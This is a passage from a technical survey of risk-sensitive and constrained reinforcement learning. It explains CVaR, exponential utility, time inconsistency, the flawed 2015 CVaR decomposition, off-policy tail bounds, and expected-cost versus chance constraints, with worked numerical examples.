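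Giving extra weight to harm can increase deaths. Suppose each person harmed counts double, and nobody has measured age. Per 100 patients, surgery then scores between −30 and 10 relative to medication, depending on the unknown correlation. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the better choice. The worst-case regret is 30 for surgery and 10 for medication, so the rule selects medication, and ten more patients per 100 die than with surgery. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar rule for outcomes with several ordered levels.

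Sarvet and Stensrud prefer to define harm as giving a patient a treatment with lower expected utility than the alternative, given the patient's known relevant characteristics. This definition, which they call *interventionist harm*, applies the expected-utility approach to groups of similar patients. A randomised trial can measure it, and it allows a doctor to choose either of two treatments that work equally well on average.

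Mueller and Pearl objected that only counterfactual reasoning can detect some harmful treatments, and gave an example that combined a trial with records of patients who chose for themselves. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that ordinary averages detect the same harm if they use the same data. Suppose that in a trial, 50% of patients survive with a drug and 50% survive without it. Outside the trial, half the patients choose the drug and 80% of them survive, while 70% of the others survive without it. For the trial average to be 50%, only 20% of those who would refuse the drug can survive when given it. Because their choice identifies them, comparing average survival within this group shows that they do far better without the drug. The rejoinder proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether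 there is harm.

Comparing harm between pairs of treatments can also produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
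- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent tuberculosis.

Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to the option that helps more patients than it harms could therefore keep cycling from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak antibiotics and back. This rule gives avoiding a side effect the same weight as avoiding death.

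Expected utility gives each treatment a single number, so it can't produce a cycle, but someone has to decide how bad each outcome is. Sawant and Stensrud show that one reasonable-looking set of utilities ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses the order. The penalty used by Li and colleagues also avoids cycles if the reference action stays fixed, though changing the reference can change the ranking.

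It is better to choose a policy by comparing average outcomes within the smallest groups the data support, because this doesn't depend on a correlation nobody can check. Kallus's bounds are still a useful warning, and the two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. With two possible outcomes, his lower bound on harm is above zero only if some measurable group does worse on average. In that case, subgroup averages can also detect any harm the data can prove, and a policy can avoid it by treating that group differently.

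## Optimising and bounding the worst outcomes

Choosing policies by group averages still leaves bad runs within each group. A designer can reduce these by training on a measure that gives the worst runs more weight than the mean does. In an example from Petrik (2023), *Safe RL*, an agent chooses pesticides for a farm. Each run lasts a year, so the farmer can't wait for good runs to make up for a failed crop.

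### Four objectives and their blind spots

The simplest change is to subtract a multiple of the variance:

maximise E[G] − λ × Var(G)

The weight λ sets how much variance lowers a policy's score. Suppose one policy always returns 100, and another returns 100 or 120 with equal probability. The second has a mean of 110 and a variance of 100. With λ = 0.5 it scores 110 − 0.5 × 100 = 60, so it ranks below the first policy, which scores 100, even though the second never returns less.

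*Exponential utility* avoids this mistake:

maximise −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βG)]

For small β, the score is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. As β grows, it approaches the worst possible return. Howard and Matheson showed how to optimise the score over a sequence of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Petrik notes a drawback, which is that the degree of caution depends on the units of reward. Suppose a policy pays $100 except in one run in a million, when it pays nothing. With β = 1 and rewards in dollars, the policy scores 13.8, so the agent prefers a guaranteed $14. If the designer records the same payments in hundreds of dollars and keeps β = 1, the agent prefers the policy.

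A designer can also maximise a quantile, q(α). An agent that maximises the 1% quantile would choose the steady policy with a defect, which loses a million in one run in a thousand, over a policy that always returns 998.

CVaR accounts for the size of that loss but ignores everything above the tail. At α = 1%, maximising CVaR means choosing a policy that always returns 10 over one that returns 9 in 1% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. Maximising a weighted sum of CVaR and the mean would avoid this choice.

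### Why past rewards matter

Reinforcement learning usually relies on *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of a run and computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for the mean because rewards already received add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which option is best. It also works for exponential utility, because

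exp(−β(r + G′)) = exp(−βr) × exp(−βG′)

and the past reward r multiplies every option by the same factor. With CVaR, past rewards can change the best action because they affect whether the run will end up in the tail.

Marthe (2026) proves in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* that exponential utilities are the only continuous measures that standard dynamic programming can optimise exactly, counting the mean as a limiting case. This holds even if the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of returns. Quantiles are even harder to optimise. Petrik points out that finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

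### Optimising CVaR step by step

CVaR becomes easier to handle with a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR(α) = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[max(z − G, 0)] }

Here z is a target return, and max(z − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a run misses the target. Suppose a policy returns 0 in 10% of runs, 50 in 20% and 100 in 70%, and α is 20%. The worst fifth of runs contains all the 0s and half of the 50s, so its average is 25. In the formula, a target of 50 gives 50 − 5 × (0.1 × 50) = 25, while targets of 0 and 100 both give 0. The α-quantile is always a best target. (A common shortcut averages every return at or below the quantile. That would give 33 here, and Petrik warns against it when returns take only a few values.)

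With the target fixed, the agent only has to minimise an average, the mean shortfall. The procedure is:

1. Choose a target z.
2. Add to the state the amount b that the run still needs. It starts at z and becomes (b − r)/γ after a reward of r.
3. Give the agent no reward until the run ends. Then charge it b if b is still positive, discounted as usual.
4. Use dynamic programming to find the policy with the smallest mean shortfall.
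5. Repeat for other targets and keep the policy with the highest value of z − (mean shortfall)/α.

Suppose chance gives the agent 0 or 10 points at the first step, with equal probability. At the second step it can take a certain 5 points or gamble on 0 or 12, also with equal probability. With α = 50%, three of the possible targets give:

| Target | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 10 | Mean shortfall | Target − 2 × shortfall |
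| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Certain 5 | Either | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | Gamble | Certain 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 22 | Gamble | Gamble | 11 | 0 |

A target of 12 gives the best CVaR, which is 6. The resulting policy takes the risky option after a low first reward and the safe option after a high one. A policy without memory of the first reward achieves a CVaR of at most 5. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) has a similar example with seven states, in which memory raises CVaR from 0.5 to 0.75.

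According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced the extra variable in 2011. It lets the algorithm search policies that depend on the state and one number instead of the whole history. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't need to randomise either. But the extra number can take any value in a continuous range, so a computer has to approximate it. The agent also gets no feedback until the end of the run, which makes it hard to tell which of its actions helped. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reformulates the problem so that the agent gets feedback along the way.

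### Learning the whole distribution

*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the full distribution of returns for each state and action. A common version stores a list of quantiles, such as those at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. After each step, the algorithm computes a sample return by adding the reward to γ times one of the next state's stored quantiles. It then moves each of the current state's quantiles up if the sample is above it and down if the sample is below it. The 5% quantile, for example, moves up by 0.05 units or down by 0.95, so it settles where 5% of samples are below it. Another version stores probabilities for a fixed grid of returns.

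Averaging the lowest quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR. Marthe shows that the worst-case error of such estimates is inversely proportional to the number of quantiles. With ten quantiles, the lowest is at 5%, so they contain almost no information about the worst 1% of returns.

An agent that knows the distribution still needs memory. In the two-step example, the certain 5 points always have a higher CVaR than the gamble when the agent considers only the second step. An agent that follows this comparison takes the 5 points every time, and its total return has a CVaR of 5 instead of 6.

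### Learning from a few bad runs

Many algorithms improve a policy by following gradients, which makes the actions in good runs more likely and those in bad runs less likely. For CVaR, the gradient uses only runs with returns below the α-quantile, each weighted by its distance from the quantile. If α is 1%, only about ten runs in a batch of 1,000 affect the policy.

This slows learning in two ways. If the agent discovers a much better strategy, the runs that use it have returns above the quantile, so the algorithm doesn't reinforce it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this "blindness to success", a term from Greenberg and colleagues. The gradient can also vanish if all the returns in the tail are equal. The worst 1% of the jackpot policy's runs all return 0, which is also its 1% quantile, so every weight is zero.

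*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues) mixes an adjustable policy with one trained to maximise the average return, so that all runs contribute to learning. This works mainly when the cautious action is also the best on average in most states. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) also uses every run. It learns a value function for the tail of worst returns, and the estimate at each step can be updated from the estimate at the next.

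Even for a fixed policy, estimating the tail of the returns takes more data than estimating the mean. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the CVaR of the worst 10% as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many runs, and the worst 1% takes about 21 times as many. Returns with heavier tails require even more runs.

Learning a good policy can be more expensive still. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study the version of CVaR that an agent applies again at every step. They prove that in the hardest problems the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

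|S||A| / ( ε² (1 − γ)² α² )

where ε is the permitted error. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies this by 100. For exponential utility, the requirement grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ), so the objective that is easiest to optimise with a known model can be very hard to learn from data.

No number of samples is enough to guarantee a policy whose worst possible return is nearly optimal. A disaster may be so unlikely that it never appears in the data, yet it still lowers the worst possible return by the full loss it would cause.

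### Rejecting the plan halfway

Under CVaR, an agent can reject its own plan partway through a run, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Researchers call this *time inconsistency*. A small decision tree from Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, can illustrate it. Half of all runs simply return 10. In the other half, the agent reaches a choice between a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 60% and −50 otherwise. Before the run starts, the two plans have these values:

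| Worst fraction α | CVaR if the agent will gamble | CVaR if it will play safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | −38 | 0 |
| 50% | −14 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 100% (the mean) | 25 | 5 |

At α = 75%, the best plan is to take the safe action. But if the run reaches the choice and the agent recalculates CVaR for the rest of the run, still at 75%, the gamble scores (0.4 × −50 + 0.35 × 100) / 0.75 = 20 and the safe action scores 0, so the agent would switch to the gamble.

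The two calculations include different runs. Calculated from the start, the worst 75% of runs include every loss of 50 but only a sixth of the wins, because the runs that return 10 rank below a win. At the choice, runs that return 10 are no longer possible, so the worst 75% include more than half of the wins.

An agent that tracks the amount still needed keeps to the plan, because with a target of 10 the mean shortfall is 10 for the safe action and 24 for the gamble. This is right if the designer cares about the distribution of outcomes over whole runs. But a patient who had reached that choice and cared about the worst 75% of their remaining possible outcomes could reasonably object.

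### Static and recursive risk

The CVaR of the total return is a *static* risk measure. A *recursive* measure applies CVaR again at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × CVaR(α) of V(s′) }

Applying the risk measure recursively restores ordinary dynamic programming and removes time inconsistency, because the agent uses the same values throughout. Mortensen and Talebi note that optimising the static measure may let an agent enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole run stays under control, while the recursive measure limits risk at each step. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, report that their recursive method consistently outperformed existing ones in problems where they could verify that the behaviour was risk-averse.

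The recursive value is harder to interpret. The policy that flips a coin at each of 100 steps to earn 1 or 0 has a static CVaR of about 46 for the worst half of runs. Its recursive CVaR is 0 because the calculation takes the worse half of every flip, even though the probability of losing all 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. The policy that flips once and repeats the result also has a recursive CVaR of 0, but for this policy half of the runs do return 0.

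The recursive value can depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability 25% and 10 otherwise. If a single draw decides the result, CVaR for the worst half is 5. If two coin flips decide it, with 0 only after two tails, CVaR is 0 after a first tail and 10 after a first head. Applying CVaR again to those two values gives 0 for the whole process. Petrik lists this as a weakness of recursive measures.

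Recursive CVaR is often more cautious than static CVaR, but not always. In the tree above with α = 75%, maximising recursive CVaR leads to choosing the gamble, even though it has the lower static CVaR. A designer who promises a minimum average return over the worst runs therefore needs to check static CVaR, whatever the agent optimised.

### A popular shortcut that fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method for static CVaR that tracks a risk level instead of the return so far. A risk level is between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the possible values with a fine grid. The method also seemed to find the best policy for every α in a single calculation. Many later algorithms used it, but Hau and colleagues proved that it can give the wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is.

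The method uses a different formula for CVaR. Imagine an adversary who may multiply the probability of any run by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest average return the adversary can produce. In the tree with α = 50%, the adversary can give the risky half of the tree any total probability ζ from 0 to 1. The average return is then

safe action: 10 − 10ζ

gamble: the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50

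If the agent commits to the safe action, the adversary sets ζ = 1 and the result is 0. If it commits to the gamble, the adversary sets ζ = 0.4 and the result is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0. But the 2015 method lets the agent choose after the adversary has fixed ζ. The adversary then does best with ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4, so the method returns a CVaR of 4, which no policy can achieve.

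The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that depends only on the current state. A similar method works for quantiles, and methods that track the return so far don't have this flaw. Hau and colleagues say their result contradicts optimality claims in several published papers and affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so its errors always make policies look safer than they are. They also showed that no fix to the method can produce a single policy that is best for every α. In their example with three actions, starting from α = 25%, 50% or 75% can lead to the same state with the same tracked risk level, 50%, but each starting α requires a different action there. They recommend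 training separate policies for the risk levels that matter.

Marthe takes another route and uses policies that are optimal for exponential utilities as building blocks to approximate the best quantile or CVaR.

### What tail training gains and costs

Cautious policies usually have a lower mean. In the tree with α = 50%, playing safe lowers the mean by 20 points and raises the average of the worst half by 14. In the earlier example with 5 guaranteed points, always gambling has the highest mean, 11, and a CVaR of 5. The CVaR-optimal policy has a mean of 10.5 and a CVaR of 6.

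Petrik compares training methods on five test problems. One of them maximises *entropic value at risk*, or EVaR, which is more pessimistic than CVaR at the same α:

EVaR(α) = max over β of { exponential-utility score at β + ln(α)/β }

Dynamic programming can optimise EVaR by solving the exponential-utility problem for a range of β. The table's scores are unlabelled but appear to be the EVaR of each policy's total return, where higher is better.

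| Training objective | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVaR | −6.73 | 5.34 | 67.4 | 189 | 303 |
| Mean | −6.53 | 2.29 | 40.6 | 186 | 300 |
| Exponential utility | −6.72 | 5.19 | 50.7 | 178 | 217 |
| CVaR | −7.06 | 3.64 | 49.0 | 82 | 93 |
| Recursive CVaR | −10.00 | −0.02 | 0.0 | 132 | 217 |

Training on EVaR helped a lot in two of the five problems and hardly at all in two others, and in the first problem the mean-trained policy scored slightly better. Recursive CVaR did worse than training on the mean in all five. The comparison doesn't include mean returns, so it doesn't show how much average return was lost in exchange for the gains. Still, these results are a reason to test a mean-trained policy's tail before replacing it, because the best policy on average may already have nearly the best tail.

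### Certifying the tail from old records

The high-confidence procedure described earlier can test a new policy's tail instead of its mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns from another policy's records. For any threshold x, the estimated probability that the new policy returns x or less is the average of

w × (1 if G ≤ x, otherwise 0)

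where w is the importance-sampling weight of each recorded run. In the dosing example, high-dose runs had a weight of 3 and low-dose runs 0.5. Suppose 10 of the 200 high-dose runs and 80 of the 800 low-dose runs returned 0.2 or less. The estimate for the new policy is (10 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 7%, compared with 9% under the baseline.

To get a guarantee, Chandak and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the probability that the return is at most x, at several values of x, and divide the allowed failure probability δ among the intervals. Because this probability can't fall as x rises, the intervals also bound it at every value in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. The most pessimistic distribution inside the band gives lower bounds on the mean, every quantile and CVaR that all hold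 simultaneously.

Suppose someone has 1,000 recorded runs of the steady policy with a defect, none of which contains the loss, and knows that no run can lose more than a million. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of runs return less than 999. If all of those runs lost a million, CVaR for the worst 1% would be about −300,000, which serves as the lower bound. The true value is about −99,100, so the bound holds on the same data that misled the t-test. But the bound is this low because it includes losses nobody has seen, and a company might reject a policy without the defect because its bound includes them too.

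Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation problem and a grid world, with δ = 0.05 and 30 trials. Their bounds on the mean were competitive with ones designed only for the mean, and their bounds on the variance often needed a tenth of the data required by a specialised method. As expected, CVaR and variance needed more data than the median. A bootstrap version gave much tighter bounds but no guarantee. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that neural networks can estimate the whole distribution from as much data as conventional methods need for the mean alone, though an estimate by itself provides no guarantee.

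The usual limits of importance sampling apply, and the future may also differ from the records. In the recommendation problem, bounds that ignored drift in customers' interests failed to contain the true distribution. Someone who knows that no probability in the distribution will shift by more than ε can widen the band by ε. A shift of one percentage point lowers the mean by at most 1% of the range of returns, but it makes a bound on the worst 1% useless, because every run in that tail could then have the worst possible return.

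## From limits on average cost to limits on the risk of each run

CVaR and similar objectives build caution into the score that the agent maximises. Most work in safe reinforcement learning leaves the score unchanged and puts a limit on a second signal, the *cost*. The designer defines the cost, which might count collisions or minutes of low blood sugar, and the agent maximises its return while keeping the cost within the limit. How well this protects a single run depends on whether the limit applies to the average cost or to the cost of each run.

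### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a cost for each action in each state and a limit d:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the total cost of a run, so this is an expected-cost constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain its popularity by the fact that costs add up in the same way as rewards. For any weight λ,

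E[G − λC] = E[G] − λ × E[C]

An agent that receives r − λc at each step therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can solve. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the problem is even easier. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the designer can find the best policy efficiently by solving a linear program.

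The *Lagrangian method* searches for the right λ during training:

1. Improve the policy using the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its average cost.
3. Replace λ by λ + η × (average cost − d), or by 0 if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.
4. Repeat.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, with an expected return of 100 and an expected cost of 40, or slowly, with an expected return of 60 and an expected cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 25. Driving fast scores 100 − 40λ and driving slowly scores 60 − 10λ, so the robot drives fast until λ passes 4/3. If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 a round and reaches 1.35 after nine rounds. The robot then drives slowly, λ falls to 1.20, and the robot drives fast again. It continues to alternate between the two speeds.

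The best policy within the limit chooses fast or slow by coin toss before each run, which gives a mean return of 80 and a mean cost of 25. The alternating policies have the same averages over many rounds of training. But the latest policy, if deployed when training stops, either exceeds the limit or has a return 20 points lower than the best policy's.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), published by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, restricts each update to policies close to the current one. Among those whose estimated cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If the current policy is already over the limit, the update reduces the cost first. Keeping the policies close together makes it possible to bound how far the cost can overshoot in one update. However, the practical version relies on approximations, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists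 no guarantee of safety or optimality for CPO. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

### Two policies with an average cost of 25

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25. One policy has a cost of 25 in every run. Another has a cost of zero in 99% of runs and 2,500 in the other 1%. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the limit. The Lagrangian penalty doesn't distinguish them, because it subtracts 25λ from both scores. If the second policy has a slightly higher expected return, the algorithm will choose it.

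Even the first policy may be unacceptable. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an expected-cost limit allows safety violations in every run as long as their total stays small enough. If the cost counts minor collisions, the first policy may have 25 per run.

The rare cost of 2,500 is also easy to miss in training. If the algorithm estimates the average cost from batches of ten runs, the estimate is zero in about 90% of batches, and λ falls after each one. In the remaining batches, the estimate is at least 250 and λ rises sharply.

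### Costs that average out within a run

An expected-cost limit also averages over time. Suppose the limit is 25, and a robot crossing a warehouse meets a crowd of people at the far end in one run out of ten. Its expected cost from that moment on is 250, and its cost in the other runs is zero. The expected cost calculated from the start is therefore 25, so the policy complies. The constraint doesn't require the robot to slow down when it meets the crowd, even though its expected remaining cost is then ten times the limit.

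Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply a limit afresh at every point in the run. After any history that the policy could produce, ending in state s, they require

expected remaining cost, given the history ≤ θ(s)

where θ(s) is the limit for that state. With a limit of 25 everywhere, the robot would have to change its behaviour near the crowd or avoid meeting one.

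This constraint still limits an average, though over a narrower set of possible futures, so it rules out the policy with the rare cost of 2,500 only if there are warning signs. If the policy sometimes enters a state from which a cost of 2,500 is certain, it breaks the limit there. But if the cost comes from a sudden fault that nothing in the history predicts, the expected remaining cost may never exceed 25.

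An ordinary CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Under the stricter requirement, a good policy may also need to depend on earlier states, as a small example from Gan and Mandal shows. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and the other does nothing. The limit on remaining cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the rewarding action, because the run may have started in state 1, so its expected return is 0. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action when the run started in state 2, for an expected return of γ/2.

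Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard. Gan and Mandal prove that finding an approximately best one remains NP-hard, even if it may exceed each limit slightly. Allowing memory makes the problem easier, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run.

Their algorithm works out, for each state, every pair of expected return and expected cost that a complying policy could achieve from there. To act, the agent takes the best pair for the starting state as its target and splits the target at each step:

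target = average of [ (reward, cost) now + γ × next target ]

Each next target must be achievable from the state that follows. In the example, the target in state 3 is (1, 1) if the run began in state 2, so the agent takes the rewarding action. If the run began in state 1, the target is (0, 0) and the agent does nothing. The agent needs to remember only this pair of numbers about the past. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the user chooses how close the policy must be to the best return and how far it may exceed each limit. However, the algorithm takes the transition probabilities as given, so it solves a planning problem rather than a learning one.

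### Limiting the probability of an unsafe run

A *chance constraint* limits how often runs go wrong. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, the designer specifies a set of safe states and requires

Pr(every state in the run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is a probability over runs of a fixed policy. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in 20 may enter an unsafe state. A chance constraint can also apply to a run's total cost. For example, it could require that at most 0.5% of runs cost more than 100. The policy that always costs 25 meets this constraint, but the one that costs 2,500 in 1% of runs violates it.

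Like a quantile, though, a chance constraint doesn't account for how far a run's cost exceeds the limit. If up to 1% of runs may cost more than 100, the second policy satisfies the constraint even if its rare cost rises to 2.5 million.

Chance constraints are harder to optimise than expected-cost constraints because the safety of a whole run doesn't split into a cost for each step. Suppose a run has 100 steps. One policy enters a danger zone at the first step in 1% of runs and stays there until the end. Another enters the zone in every run, but only for one step, at a random time. The first policy is unsafe in 1% of runs and the second in all of them. But at any given step, both have a 1% chance of being in the zone, so both average one unsafe step per run. A penalty on unsafe steps therefore adds the same expected cost to both policies, however large the penalty is.

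A per-step cost can still serve as a conservative substitute, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. Capping that expected number at δ therefore guarantees that the chance constraint is met, but the cap can be far too strict. At δ = 1%, it rules out the first policy, which meets the chance constraint but averages 100 times as many unsafe steps as the cap allows.

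### Learning from whole-run safety

To train on the chance constraint directly, an algorithm has to know how a small change to the policy affects the probability of a safe run. Let I be 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues show that, for runs that start in a safe state,

gradient of Pr(safe run) = E[ I × sum over steps of the gradient of ln π(a | s) ]

The algorithm makes every action in a safe run slightly more likely and learns nothing about safety from an unsafe run. The usual gradient for rewards credits an action only with the rewards that come after it. The safety gradient credits each action according to whether the whole run was safe, because later caution can't make up for an earlier failure.

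Weighting each run by I wastes a lot of data while the policy is still poor. If 99% of runs are unsafe, only 1% contribute to the safety gradient. A second estimator replaces I at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, as long as the run has been safe so far. If a robot collides at step 16 of 20, its earlier actions can still contribute to the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that these weights have lower variance than I, but they don't prove the same for the full gradient.

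The algorithm combines this gradient with the one for rewards, using a weight λ that it adjusts after every run. With δ = 0.05, an unsafe run raises λ by 0.95 units and a safe one lowers it by 0.05, so λ stops drifting when one run in 20 is unsafe. The safety theorem covers the average over all the policies that training produces, so the last policy could still break the limit, as the fast-driving robot did. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm nearly finishes optimising the policy before each change to λ, but in the experiments it took only one optimisation step each time.

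Chen and colleagues claim that chance constraints offer a better trade-off between safety and reward. Their theorem compares the best return under the chance constraint, P, with the best return under the conservative cap on unsafe steps, Q:

Q ≤ P ≤ Q + λ* × δ × T/(T + 1)

A run has T + 1 states. λ* measures how much return a slightly looser cap would add. Every policy that meets the cap also meets the chance constraint, so the chance constraint gives the agent more policies to choose from, and P is at least Q. This doesn't show that a chance constraint is better than every expected-cost limit, because a designer could choose a looser cap and test how often whole runs are safe.

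The experimental evidence for the claim is stronger. In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land while keeping its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95% safe landings. PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of benchmarks.

| Constraint in training | Safe landings | PointGoal1 safety | PointGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety | CarGoal1 return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
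| None | 84.3% | 80.6% | 14.8 | 79.9% | 17.7 |
| Expected cost | 89.0% | 89.4% | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 |
| Chance, second estimator | 95.3% | 94.3% | 6.8 | 99.1% | 14.6 |

The chance constraint gave better safety and higher returns than the expected-cost constraint in both navigation tasks, although in PointGoal1 both constraints reduced the return to less than half of its unconstrained level. The first estimator reached 93.3% safe landings, below the target.

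The averages may also hide some failed training runs. In CarGoal1, the mean safety under the expected-cost constraint was 89.4%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, compared with 2 under the chance constraint. The expected-cost figures would result if nine policies out of ten were almost always safe and the tenth never was.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make a chance constraint on total cost easier to handle by tracking how much of the allowed cost remains. This resembles the method for CVaR that tracks how much return a run still needs. They compute a table of the probability q that a run will exceed its budget, given the state s, the remaining budget b and the time t:

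q(s, b, t) = average over next states s′ of q(s′, b − cost, t + 1)

At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 and must cross two streets. Each street is crowded with probability 10%, independently, and crossing a crowded street costs 8. Before the second street, the probability of exceeding the budget is 0 if the robot has 10 left and 10% if it has 2 left. Before the first street, the probability is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The robot can also use these probabilities to choose its actions. After crossing one crowded street, it could wait for the second to clear, which would be unnecessary if it still had its full budget.

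Lu and Yi keep the table finite by rounding the starting budget down and each cost up, and by cutting off the run once discounting has made later costs negligible. The rounding slightly overstates the policy's risk, so a policy that passes the test also satisfies the original constraint.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm samples the same number of transitions for every action in every state. It forms a set of plausible probabilities for each state-action pair and uses the worst of them at every step of the calculation. With high probability over the samples, the resulting bounds on q hold for all policies at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. In the diabetes simulation, by contrast, the researchers had to divide the permitted failure probability among 28 tests. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated return among those that pass,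 or "unresolved" if none does.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

|S||A| × [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

Here ε is the permitted shortfall in return and ρ is a safety margin. The return guarantee compares the chosen policy only with policies whose probability of exceeding the budget is at most δ − ρ. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems. The first term is the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning, so in this sense chance constraints don't make it harder to learn a good policy.

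The second term can still be very large, because ρ can't be bigger than δ. With 100 combinations of state and action, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the first term contributes 400,000 samples. If the permitted risk is 0.1% per run, ρ is at most 0.001, and the second term contributes a billion samples.

The method assumes its samples come from a simulator, or something equivalent, that can try any action in any state, including dangerous ones. It also assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planner can find the best policy that passes the test. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a planner would be fast. Their experiments used artificial problems and a standard model of a small power grid with energy storage. They also give a version that learns from whole runs without estimating transition probabilities and checks each accepted policy on independent data.

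### Humanoid and drone tests

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep policies safe throughout training on a more realistic scale. Their method lets PPO propose a change ξ to the policy's parameters and accepts it if

α × V + (gradient of V) · ξ + (β/2) × |ξ|² ≤ 0

V is the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so it is negative when the policy is within the limit. The positive constants α and β control how cautious the method is. A policy well within its limit may therefore become somewhat riskier, while one over the limit has to become safer. If the proposed change fails the test, the algorithm makes the closest change that passes.

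The theory covers chance constraints as well as expected-cost constraints. If a policy starts safe, then with high probability over the sampled runs, any violation of its limit during training is bounded by an amount that depends on estimation errors. The probability that this bound fails grows with the number of updates. For a neural network with 100,000 parameters, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1% per update, the theorem would require about 400 million runs per update, even if no component of a gradient estimate were ever larger than 1. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments don't meet this requirement and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

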